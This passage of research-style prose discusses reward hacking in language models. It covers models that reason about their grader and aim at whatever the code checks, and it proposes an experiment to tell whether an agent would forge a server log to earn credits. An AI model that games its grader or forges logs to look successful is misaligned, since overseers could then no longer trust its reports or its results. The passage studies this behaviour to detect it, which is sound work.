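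Using several measurements still makes forgery harder, so a small network that learns only from what it tries may never discover how to forge them all. A language model that reasons about its grader is a more difficult case, because it can aim at "whatever the code checks", however many measurements that involves. Højmark and colleagues make a similar point about adding more varied training episodes. A model that correctly anticipates the grader in those episodes earns full reward, so training does not correct it.

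Their method could still help identify the credit agent's drive. Engineers could train one copy on documents in which the grader reads the server log, and another on documents in which the grader ignores the log and submits test jobs. They would then give both copies a chance to forge the log when doing so would bring no real credits. An agent with a drive for the allocation should leave the log alone in both cases, and an agent that wants a high reading in the log should forge it in both. An agent that wants reward should forge it only if it believes the grader reads the log. If neither copy forged anything, the result would be harder to interpret, because Højmark and colleagues found that models often failed to recall what they had learned from the documents on more complex tasks.
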